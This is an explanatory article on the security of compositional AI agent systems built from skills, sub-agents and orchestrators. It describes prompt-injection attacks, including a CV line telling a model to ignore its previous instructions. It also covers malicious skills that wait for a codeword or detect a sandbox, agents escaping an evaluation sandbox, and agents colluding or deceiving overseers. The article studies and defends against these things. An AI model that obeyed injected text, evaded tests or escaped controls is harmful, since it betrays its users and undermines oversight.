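# Compositional AI agent architectures: are systems built from narrow components easier to secure?

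## What is a compositional agent system, and what does securing one mean?

A compositional agent system is software in which a language model completes tasks using separately made parts. These parts can be functions that the model calls, packages of written instructions that it loads when a job needs them, or other language models that take over a share of the work. The popular systems Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw all accept such parts, many of which come from third parties. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* that ClawHub, a public registry, hosts thousands of instruction packages.

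Some security researchers think building a system from narrow parts could make it easier to secure, because a developer can limit and test a small part more easily than a general-purpose system. Others point out that the connections between parts can create failures that no test of a single part would reveal. Much of the dispute concerns what the parts share with one another and who is attacking.

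### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own only generates text, by repeatedly computing a likely next token (a word or a fragment of one) and appending it. An *agent* is a language model that takes actions through software to complete a task. Engineers call this software the *harness*. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps state and has effects outside itself. A *tool* is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending an email.

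To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the function and its inputs. The harness, not the model, then runs the function or refuses to, and adds the result to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until it outputs an answer instead of another request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One turn of conversation can contain many rounds of model output and tool calls, and the prompt for each new turn includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns. The text a model can see when it produces its next output is its *context window*.

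A small office task shows the pieces at work. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, imagine an assistant that searches for files containing this month's invoices and emails the information to the accounting department. As a single agent it needs three tools:

```
employee's request
        |
        v
      agent  <------>  list files / read file / send email

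one context window: the request, every file opened, every tool result
```

The model requests a list of files, reads them one by one, and then writes an email. When it writes the email, its context window holds the employee's request and the text of every file it opened, whether or not it was an invoice, as one continuous text. The same agent can also send email.

A component's *capabilities* are the things it can do, such as reading files and sending email. A *permission* is a capability that the harness grants and can withhold, whatever the model outputs. If the harness allows email only to the accounting department's address, a request to email a stranger fails no matter why the model wrote it. (Older computer security literature uses "capability" to mean an unforgeable ticket that gives its holder access to an object.)

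### Skills share one context window

A *skill* is a package of written instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context window at startup. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads the skill's main file, and then any supporting file it needs. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents, which keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file and includes a script that extracts form fields. The agent can run that script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context.

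Suppose the company installs two skills in its invoice assistant, one for recognising suppliers' invoices and one for the format the accounting department wants. According to Anthropic's documentation, a skill loaded in Claude Code enters the conversation as a message and normally stays there for the rest of the session. The same model therefore reads both skills' instructions alongside the invoices, even though the skills look like separate modules.

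Zhu and colleagues put this in a formula. Let *W*ₜ be the context window at step *t*, *M* the model and *S* the skill it has selected. Then

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ ⊕ output(*M*, *S*, *W*ₜ),

where ⊕ means appending text, and the output includes the model's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Whatever one skill causes the model to write becomes input for the next. It can change how a later skill runs, and also which skill the model selects.

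Permissions are shared in much the same way. In Claude Code, a skill's author can list "allowed tools" in its header, which lets the agent use those tools without asking the user for approval. Every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary settings, and to block one, the user has to write a separate rule that denies it. A skill can thus give itself broad access, and Anthropic advises users to review the skills in a project before trusting the project. The main exception to the sharing is a setting that runs a skill in its own sub-agent.

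### Sub-agents exchange messages

A *sub-agent* is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent and reports back. The agent that divides the task, delegates the parts and uses the results is the *orchestrator*. Here is the invoice assistant again, divided this way:

```
employee's request
        |
        v
  orchestrator  ---- one file to check ---->  reader
  (list files)  <--- report ----------------  (read file)
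        |
        |       ---- summary to send ------>  mailer
        +------ <--- confirmation ----------  (send email)
```

The orchestrator starts a reader for each file. Each reader opens its file and reports whether it is an invoice and, if so, who it is from and how much it is for. The orchestrator collects the reports and passes a summary to the mailer. No single agent now has both the full text of the files and the tool for sending email.

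In Claude Code, a sub-agent ordinarily starts with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic, the parent agent passes it only a task description and gets back only its final message, while the tool calls and results in between stay inside the sub-agent. A variant called a fork lacks this separation because it copies the whole conversation so far. The developer can also list the tools a sub-agent may use, and the sub-agent has no access to any others. Without a list, it receives every tool available to sub-agents.

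Sub-agents with separate context windows are still connected in other ways. They start in the same working directory as the main conversation, so one agent can write a file that another later reads. They also inherit some permission settings. According to Anthropic, if the user sets the main conversation in Claude Code to skip permission prompts, the sub-agent skips them too, even if its own definition has a stricter setting.

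The report a sub-agent sends back is also a connection, because the orchestrator's model reads its text. Claude Code scans the report for patterns that imitate the harness's own markers and disables them. But it never removes or rewords what the sub-agent wrote, so a misleading sentence in plain English reaches the orchestrator's model unchanged.

Authority can also pass along these connections. The orchestrator in the diagram has no email tool, but it can get an email sent by asking the mailer. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, points out that an attack's impact depends on which authority the attacker can reach through an agent, as well as on which agents the attacker can reach. The review defines a multi-agent system by its separately addressable participants, however many models run them. By that definition, ten sub-agents running on one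 model form a multi-agent system, but a single agent with twenty skills does not. Both are *composed systems*, meaning wholes formed by components and the connections between them.

### Prompt injection

Suppose someone has placed a file in the folder that looks like an invoice but contains a line telling the assistant to read the other files and email their contents to a given address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this case to show how a simple version of the invoice agent can be attacked. This is a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads so that the model will follow them.

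The attack works because a prompt has no reliable boundary between instructions and data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The employee's request and the attacker's line are both part of that text. In the paper's example, a candidate applying through a recruitment system that scores CVs hides a sentence in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply.

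His title makes a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by telling the database which part of a query is data, and the database will never execute that part. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, mark outside content as data or filter out suspicious text, but these measures make a successful attack less likely without ruling it out. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into using its privileges. He advises designers to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools, and to put the limits in ordinary software outside the model.

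With the single invoice agent, anyone who can get a file into the folder might, at worst, read every file the agent can read and send email from the company's account.

### Three attackers

Whoever wrote that file is one of three attackers who matter for composed systems, and each threatens a different property. *Confidentiality* means that information reaches only those who should have it. *Integrity* means that nobody changes data, decisions or actions without authority. The third property is specific to AI models. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as helping with fraud, and this refusal mostly protects people outside the system.

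An attacker doesn't need an account on the system to write text that an agent will later read. The attacker could be a supplier, a stranger who sends an email or the owner of a web page. The injected line threatens confidentiality if it makes the agent send files out of the company. If it changes the bank account number in the summary, it damages integrity without leaking any secrets.

The malicious user types the requests, and mainly threatens the system's ability to refuse harmful ones. An employee who directly asks the assistant for a forged invoice in a real supplier's name may be refused. To avoid this, the employee might ask one agent to copy the supplier's layout, another to draft payment terms and a third to fill in new bank details. Users can also attack integrity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who tries to use prompt injection to make a car dealer's chatbot grant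 a large discount.

An attacker who writes one of the components starts inside the system. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct Claude to leak data or take actions the user never intended, which threatens both confidentiality and integrity. Zhu and colleagues study an attacker who publishes two or more skills that the victim installs. This attacker can change anything in those skills, including scripts, but cannot change the model, the harness, the user's input or other people's skills.

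Yang and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls shared infrastructure, such as the coordinator or the message router. Limits on individual components offer little protection against such an attacker because the attacker may control the software that enforces them.

Calling a composed system "secure" therefore means little without specifying an attacker and a security property. A design that stops injected text from triggering emails may not stop a user with a harmful project. The model is also only part of what needs securing. Anthropic observes that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

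### Least privilege, and three ways to be narrow

The oldest advice on the subject is the principle of *least privilege*, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. They give the military rule of "need to know" as an example.

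In the invoice assistant, the reader needs to open files but not to send email. David C passes on a stricter version of the idea from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The single invoice agent cannot follow this rule and still finish its work, because once it has read a supplier's file it should have only a supplier's privileges, which don't include sending email from the company's account.

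Least privilege presupposes that somebody has settled what the job is. That is easy enough for invoices. For a general office assistant, which might get any request at all, the smallest sufficient set of privileges comes close to everything. This is one reason for interest in "narrow" components, but the word has three meanings, and arguments about safety often slide between them. A component can be narrow in its *permissions*. It can be narrow in its *competence*, meaning how well its model performs and judges. Or it can have a narrow *view of the task*, seeing only a part of the request and of the material. The possible parts of the invoice assistant show how far these come apart:

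| Component | Permissions | Competence | View of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice skill loaded into the single agent | Broad: the agent's other tools stay callable | That of the agent's model | Broad: the whole conversation |
| Reader with no tool list | Broad: every tool available to sub-agents | By default, that of the main model | Narrow at the start: one task description |
| Reader that can open only its assigned file, on a strong model | Narrow | Broad | Narrow |
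| Mailer on a small, cheap model, free to write to any address | One tool, with wide reach | Narrow | Narrow: the summary and the instruction to send it |

The harness can enforce narrow permissions even when the model behaves badly, but it can't enforce limits on the model's competence. A weak model may be unable to carry out a sophisticated attack, but it may also miss an obvious sign that a message is fraudulent. Developers usually choose small models for sub-agents to save money, and using a smaller model doesn't by itself reduce a sub-agent's permissions.

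A narrow view protects confidentiality because a reader that has seen only one file cannot reveal the contents of another. This protection lasts only while the reader's permissions are also narrow. The reader with no tool list starts with a single task description, but it can open the rest of the folder, and an injected line may prompt it to do so. A narrow view can also make it harder to detect a malicious user. A sub-agent that sees only a request to copy an invoice layout cannot tell that the next sub-agent will fill in a false account number.

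## Why build from specialised agents rather than one general model?

The argument for building AI out of narrow parts predates language-model agents. It began with researchers' fear that a single, very capable AI would pursue goals its developers never intended, not with concern about prompt injection. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that nobody needed to build such a system, because a large set of limited systems could do the same work. Later writers extended the argument to security and privacy, and companies saw advantages in speed and cost.

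### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. Its basic unit is the *service*. In his summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that does a task with limits on its results, resources and time. A translation system is a service even if it translates better than any person and knows a great deal of history and engineering.

A set of such services could still do almost anything, because one of them could build new services. When no existing service can do a job, the builder trains a new system or combines existing ones. The set as a whole then has general ability without any single service needing it.

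The safety argument for specialised agents starts with the limits on their tasks. A system with a long-term goal has an incentive to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal, but neither helps a translation service whose task ends when it delivers a document. Developers also optimise each service for its own task, which Drexler expects to remove behaviour that doesn't help with that task. Shah compares this to vehicle design, where engineers optimise a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and neither becomes a "generally capable vehicle".

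If services communicate only through defined channels, developers can infer what information a service could have from the inputs it has received, even when they cannot interpret its inner workings. Services can also compete and check one another's work. Drexler therefore argues that the whole system need not behave like one agent with one goal, even if every service in it behaves like an agent.

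Such a service has a narrow view of the task, and developers may also restrict its resources, but its competence can be as broad as they like. Drexler states that keeping a system focused on a task does not require limiting its knowledge of the world. He also warns that these services could strengthen bad actors and help people build dangerous agents, and he leaves open how to keep a set of services from starting to act like a single agent.

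### Ngo's and Soares's objections

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo's main objection to Drexler's model is that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo doubts that many complex tasks can be divided cleanly between services. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and which kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the comments. He accepts the use of modules but objects to requiring that people specify or at least understand them, because systems that learn their own internal structure have repeatedly beaten hand-designed ones. Shah makes the same point. He expects services to arrive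 first because structured approaches need less computing power, but he expects a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build one.

A person or system must also combine the services. Ngo argues that an overseer that could do this for unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans over long periods. An overseer with its own goal could use all the other services to pursue that goal. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, so the dispute is again about whether a system built this way could compete.

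People might not stay in charge either. If a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The services may then merge into one system with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

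Nate Soares put the objection as a dilemma in July 2022, in an imagined dialogue that he warned might misrepresent Drexler. If developers split AI into separate services, he expects one of two results. The services may lack whatever makes intelligence powerful and so not matter. Or one of them may contain enough general intelligence to bring back the entire alignment problem, the problem of getting a capable AI to pursue what its developers intend. Soares also expects developers of undivided systems to reach dangerous capabilities before people using limited services could prevent it, which could happen even if every service were safe.

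A service that writes plans is a good test of the disagreement. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked what would stop such a service from producing a plan to cure cancer that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might interfere. A limited planning task can still produce a plan without limits. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan, where people could find them more easily, though he admitted he couldn't fully explain why this seemed easier to address. His reply depends on someone examining the plan before another component carries it out.

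### Role architectures: one strong model, many limited jobs

Drexler had expected separate specialised systems, but a single general language model turned out to be able to translate, write code and answer medical questions. He has since conceded that this significantly weakens, but does not quite defeat, his claim that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services.

Drexler adapted the proposal into what he calls *role architectures*, in which AI systems fill separate roles, each with designated inputs and possible actions. For an ambitious project, some roles propose plans, others evaluate them, and people use the evaluations to choose between the plans. Further roles carry out the chosen plan in small steps and revise it as results come in. Each piece of work is an *episode*, meaning that the model starts with no memory of the last one. Where a job needs lasting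 memory, Drexler wants it in a form that people can audit.

He requires only that the models usually do roughly what people want. The arrangement should survive their occasional serious mistakes, so no single proposal, evaluation or action should carry high stakes. In the invoice assistant, one role might propose a payment and a second might compare it with the purchase order before an employee approves it.

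This gives Drexler an answer to Soares, because the design doesn't require any part to be unintelligent. The same powerful model can fill every role and even help design the roles. That also partly answers Ngo's point about essays, since one strong model could hold the whole idea while another criticises the draft. Drexler thinks the success of systems that learn their own structure concerns how to build models and has little bearing on how to organise their work. Even a model that can do everything needs different instructions for different jobs. Complex work also has parts however it is organised, and giving all of it to one system hides them.

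However, the second half of Soares's dilemma still holds under this answer. A role may well contain a model generally intelligent enough to be dangerous, and safety then depends on the limits around the role. The main remaining dispute is whether those limits would hold against a model far more capable than its overseers.

The "specialists" in today's systems are often one general model, or close relatives from one developer, with different instructions. Copies of a model have the same training, so they may share values and mistakes. Drexler replies that developers can make copies differ through training and prompts, and need not give them shared memory or a way to communicate. He also argues that secret cooperation is fragile when models have different knowledge and roles, and when critics compete to find flaws and have no memory of earlier interactions. These arguments address deliberate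 cooperation, but copies can also make the same mistake independently. For example, two copies checking the same invoice can both accept a forged letterhead.

Separate roles still limit each copy's permissions and what it sees of the task, however similar the copies are. The similarity matters more in designs that rely on one copy to catch another's errors.

### Bounding competence as well

In a more recent position paper, *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues go further than Drexler. They want developers to limit what the parts can do, including how well they plan, and call the result a bounded multi-agent system. An agent can be excellent at a small range of tasks and still be narrow in their sense, as a calculator is excellent at arithmetic but useless for proving theorems.

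They list six parts of an agent that a developer could limit. The last column below matches these to the three meanings of "narrow".

| Part of the agent | Ways to limit it | What becomes narrow |
|---|---|---|
| What it perceives | Restrict data access, filter inputs | View of the task |
| What it does | Restrict tools and permissions, fix the form of its messages | Permissions |
| Memory | Cap the context or storage, make it forget | View of the task, and some competence |
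| Internal representations | Simplify or compress its picture of the world | Competence |
| Planning and computation | Train it to look only a short way ahead, cap its planning budget | Competence |
| Goals | Give it narrow tasks, penalise side effects | What it tries to do, which is none of the three |

The harness can enforce the first two rows, as well as a cap on context or computing time. The other limits mostly depend on training, and the paper lists basic unanswered questions about them. For example, if a developer restricts how far ahead an agent plans, the agent might compensate with some other resource. It is also unclear whether to build a limited agent from scratch or to constrain a general one. According to the paper, training a model on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour on problems outside that task, so narrow training is not automatically safer.

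Hyland and colleagues expect that, if the limits work, narrow agents will be easier to predict and, having little ability to scheme, less likely to hide goals of their own. They also expect that investigators could trace a failure to one agent or connection and repair that part without rebuilding the rest. They support these predictions mainly with reasoning and comparisons to firms, markets and immune systems, so the predictions still need testing.

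Their approach to checking interactions starts with a contract for each agent that states what inputs it may receive, what outputs it may produce, which tools and data it may use, how much computing power it may consume and what records it must keep. Software can then monitor every tool call and handover between agents, and log or stop each one. Messages should be readable, traceable to their sender, and hard to use for prompt injection or hidden codes. Monitors can also check the messages for signs that agents are working together against the system's purpose.

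A contract covers one agent or one connection. To explain how contracts might together make a whole system safe, the paper uses a chart with one axis for each ability, such as coding or planning. A task needs a certain amount of each, and a safety boundary marks the amount at which harm becomes possible. A general agent strong enough for many tasks is likely to cross the boundary somewhere. Several specialists might together cover the same task without crossing it.

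The paper acknowledges that abilities may combine in ways the chart does not show, and that modest amounts of several abilities may be enough for harm even when no single one is excessive. It says the field still needs to develop an "algebra of agent composition", a theory that predicts what a combination of agents can do from what each agent can do. Until that theory exists, the paper considers it insufficient to assess agents one at a time.

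They also address Ngo's worry about the overseer. An orchestrator with unrestricted information and tools would recreate the single general agent at a higher level, so they propose limiting orchestrators to routing tasks, having several orchestrators check one another, and referring safety-critical decisions to people. They partly concede Soares's dilemma, acknowledging that open-ended research and strategic planning may be hard to divide and that overspecialised agents can fail in unfamiliar situations. They would therefore let the system call on a general agent or a person when it needs one. When a useful ability is also dangerous, they would separate it from the authority to act. This brings their proposal close to Drexler's, since both place a capable model within limited permissions.

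### What teams of agents gain and what they cost

Developers also use several agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Agents can work in parallel, and each has its own context window, so a team can process more text than one agent. Simple tasks can go to small, cheap models, a point for which Hyland and colleagues cite *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by Belcak and colleagues. A divided system can also keep data separate and let different organisations run their own agents.

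Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts sub-agents to look into different aspects at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. In one example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which the single agent failed to do by searching one by one. Running sub-agents and tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

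The team of agents also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from using more tokens, which a single agent could also do up to the limit of its context window. Anthropic also says that the approach suits tasks with many independent parts, and that most coding tasks have fewer of these than research does.

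Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this difference in spending. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and task prompts and matched their total computing budgets. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with one agent and with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
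- In an orchestrated team, one agent divides the work and checks the results.
- Peers debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents talk among themselves.

The table gives average success rates. The middle column shows the relative change from one agent to an orchestrated team.

| Tasks | One agent | Change with an orchestrated team | Best team |
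|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | Orchestrated, 63.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | Peers, 34.7% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | Peers, 66.4% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | Hybrid, 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | Independent, 35.0% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | Hybrid, 34.6% |

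Dividing the work made little difference on average (−0.3% across all tasks and team types) but a large difference in particular cases. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's regulatory filings while others studied its operations and news about it. In Minecraft, where crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, the orchestrator created unnecessary jobs, such as asking one agent to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The team used up its budget on messages.

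Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This finding held up best under the paper's stricter statistical checks. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models exceed that rate on more tasks, so they may gain less from working in teams on the same tasks. The software and command-line results are less certain because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

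Kim and colleagues report that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures are not counts of mistakes. They estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. Measured by failed tasks, they put the increase at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times. Checking did reduce some mistakes. Agents failed to use information they already had in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, and in 8.3% with an orchestrator. Nobody was attacking these systems, so the result cannot show that an orchestrator would catch a deliberate deception.

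Checking and coordination take extra turns and tokens. An orchestrated team needed an average of 27.7 turns where a single agent needed 7.2, and achieved about a third as much success per token. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams of agents building applications, token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose beyond that, while the team's total kept growing.

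Using cheap models as specialists saves less than their price suggests, because they can make the whole system perform worse. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in orchestrated teams on the web research tasks, the mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the strong model. Strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator, which counts against the common practice of saving money on sub-agents. The effect of weak sub-agents on security is a separate concern.

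Keeping data separate also causes some of a team's drawbacks, because each agent must compress what it knows into messages, and details get lost. The invoice assistant suits a team because a reader can judge each file without seeing the rest. But if a supplier disputes a bill, the agent handling the dispute may need the contract, the delivery records and months of correspondence together. Dividing them among agents would protect the data but make the answer worse.

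## How far can one component be tested and locked down on its own?

The argument for narrow components assumes that a developer can limit and test each one before joining it to the others. *Locking down* a component means fixing its permissions, inputs, outputs and version so that they cannot change in use. To lock down the reader in the invoice assistant, a developer would list what it may do, use software to block everything else, restrict the format of its report, run it in isolation, fix its version and then test it.

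Ordinary software can carry out most of these steps. Testing is harder, especially when a stranger wrote the component. The best evidence comes from public skills, because researchers have examined hundreds of thousands of them.

### Listing what a component may do

The reader's list is short because the reader only has to open one file. Skills from public registries rarely come with such a list. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) compared what 6,309 skills declared with what their files would let an agent do. About half could run shell commands, which give direct control of the operating system. About 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could read credentials such as passwords and access keys.

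Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do. Only 166 of the 6,061 skills (less than 3%) had a list that matched their contents. Someone who checks the header before installing a skill therefore learns little about the authority it will use.

Phone apps tend to have the opposite fault and request more permissions than they need, because the phone blocks whatever an app has not requested. A skill's header blocks nothing, and it has no term for declaring that the skill reads credentials. The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on a language model's reading of the files and because the company behind the study builds the scanner.

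*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a permission system closer to Android's. Each skill declares its permissions in a manifest, and software turns the declarations into grants and checks them whenever an agent tries to use the skill.

Even an accurate list may be too broad for a particular task. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of a skill whose stated purpose is to record a user's work sessions locally and produce a report. Sending those records elsewhere would exceed that purpose, even though sending data is normal for an email skill. SkillScope therefore judges each action by whether the user's current task permits and requires it.

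### Withholding everything else

A developer can tell a model which tools it may use, or use software to remove the others. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares the two methods on 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a forbidden tool. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to issue an urgent refund. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

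| Model | No guidance | Allowed tools listed in the prompt | Other tools removed by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the model never sees the forbidden tools and the software rejects any call to one. The other figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Uppala made the models choose a tool every time, which ruled out refusal. The models are also small or older. Stronger ones may follow the list more reliably, but the software's guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

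The guarantee covers which actions are possible, but an allowed action can still be the wrong one. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tests a check that limits which files an agent may delete. Across 1,350 trials, the agent deleted nothing outside the permitted set. In 31 of another 42 trials, however, attacks led the agent to delete files within the permitted set that it should have kept.

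Uppala's software also offers no protection when an agent hands work to another agent with broader permissions, as the invoice assistant's orchestrator does with the mailer.

### Fixing the output, the surroundings and the version

A developer can limit what a component passes on by restricting the form of its output. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), an agent that reads untrusted material may send only approved types of data, never free text, to the agent that acts. The invoice reader might return a yes or no and an amount. Neither can contain an instruction to email files to a stranger, though the amount can still be false. The design also caps the length of lists so an attacker cannot encode a message in a long series of values.

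Isolation means running the component in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts the files and network connections it can reach. Sandboxes can fail. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents got out of an evaluation environment through a software download service they were allowed to use.

Fixing a component's version matters because test results apply only to the version tested. Many skills fetch other software when they run. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared such a dependency, and 99% of them had at least one with no fixed version. Whoever maintains that software can change what the skill does, even if the skill's author changes nothing.

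Someone else can also take over the skill itself. Some registries link to GitHub repositories instead of storing skills themselves. If a repository's owner gives up their account name, an attacker may be able to register it and publish something else at the old address. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports 121 skills that attackers could have taken over through seven abandoned repositories. People had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names so that nobody else could use them.

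A developer therefore has to lock the versions of a skill's main file and everything it depends on. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) presents a system that compares the skill and all its dependencies with the versions someone approved, at the moment the skill is used. This check does not cover whether the approval was sensible.

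### What a passed test establishes

If the reader passes its tests, the developer knows that this version, with this model and these permissions, behaved acceptably on the test files. To conclude that it is safe in use, the developer must also assume that the tests included everything that would trigger bad behaviour, that the component behaves the same way outside the tests, and that nothing relevant changes afterwards.

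An attacker can defeat the first two assumptions by making a malicious skill wait for a codeword or check for signs of a sandbox. In any one run, even an honest skill does only a few of the things it could do. Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their skills and recorded only 518 (about 8%) using a shell, although half could have. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *The Devil Wears Markdown* that a clean sandbox run is not enough to call a skill benign.

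Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *PACE* that a safe skill and one that leaks data can produce identical evidence before installation, so a check that relies on this evidence cannot tell them apart. Their system therefore checks every tool call immediately before it runs, comparing the call's effects with what the user's request authorised. Across eight security benchmarks, it had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons. It reduced ordinary performance by at most three percentage points.

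Testing a skill alone also cannot reveal harm that arises only when it runs alongside another.

### Why two counts of dangerous skills disagree

Two studies from early 2026 are often cited for how dangerous public skills are, and their headline figures differ more than a hundredfold.

| | Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User* |
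|---|---|---|
| Skills collected | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Skills examined | 31,132 | 98,380 |
| Method | Search for risky patterns, then a language model's judgement | Search for risky patterns, then run the suspects and review them by hand |
| Result | 26.1% with at least one vulnerability pattern, 5.2% with a high-severity one | 157 confirmed malicious, or 0.16% |

The 26.1% includes skills with malicious code, careless code or patterns that could merely enable harm, and Liu, Wang and colleagues state that their method cannot reliably separate these. Even a dependency with no fixed version is enough for a skill to be counted. The 5.2% is closer to a count of suspected attacks, because it includes only skills with a pattern such as hidden instructions or code that collects credentials. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the method's flags were correct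 and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Allowing for variation between runs of the model, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate the true share of vulnerable skills at 23% to 30%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues began in a similar way, with a pattern search that flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%. This is close to the earlier study's 5.2%, so most of the difference between 5.2% and 0.16% comes from their next steps. They ran each flagged skill in a sandbox containing fake credentials and recorded its network connections and file access, which raised an alarm for 762 skills. Two researchers then compared the behavior of each of these with its description and confirmed 157 as deliberately malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools that handle sensitive things, such as password managers.

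The 157 confirmed attacks are a minimum, because each sandbox run was limited to 60 seconds and nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The researchers later read 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that share holds for all the unconfirmed suspects, the total is about 235. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. Such triggers aren't necessarily malicious, but if a tenth of the unconfirmed suspects with them were attacks, the total would be more than three times 157.

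The samples also differ. Both studies used the same two registries, but one of these grew from 15,082 skills to 73,193 in the month between the studies. In the later study, a single actor who imitated well-known brands published 85 of the 157 malicious skills, so one campaign can double the rate.

Both counts miss any skills that the registries had removed before the snapshots were taken. Liu, Wang and colleagues left out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, and malicious skills are probably more common among those. Including them would probably raise the 5.2% figure and widen the gap between the studies.

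The October 2026 data fit this explanation. Pandey and colleagues' scanner judged 5.4% of skills malicious or suspicious, mostly from reading the files. It flagged 303 skills as threats by reading them and 44 by running them, but only 11 by both methods. To look for missed threats, reviewers read in full 140 of the skills labelled benign and found none. With 95% confidence, at most about 2.1% of the benign labels are wrong, so up to about 125 of the 5,971 skills labelled benign could still be malicious.

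### Scanners and their false alarms

Registries scan skills automatically, and the results depend heavily on the scanner. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners on two registries flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, only 33 were flagged by all five.

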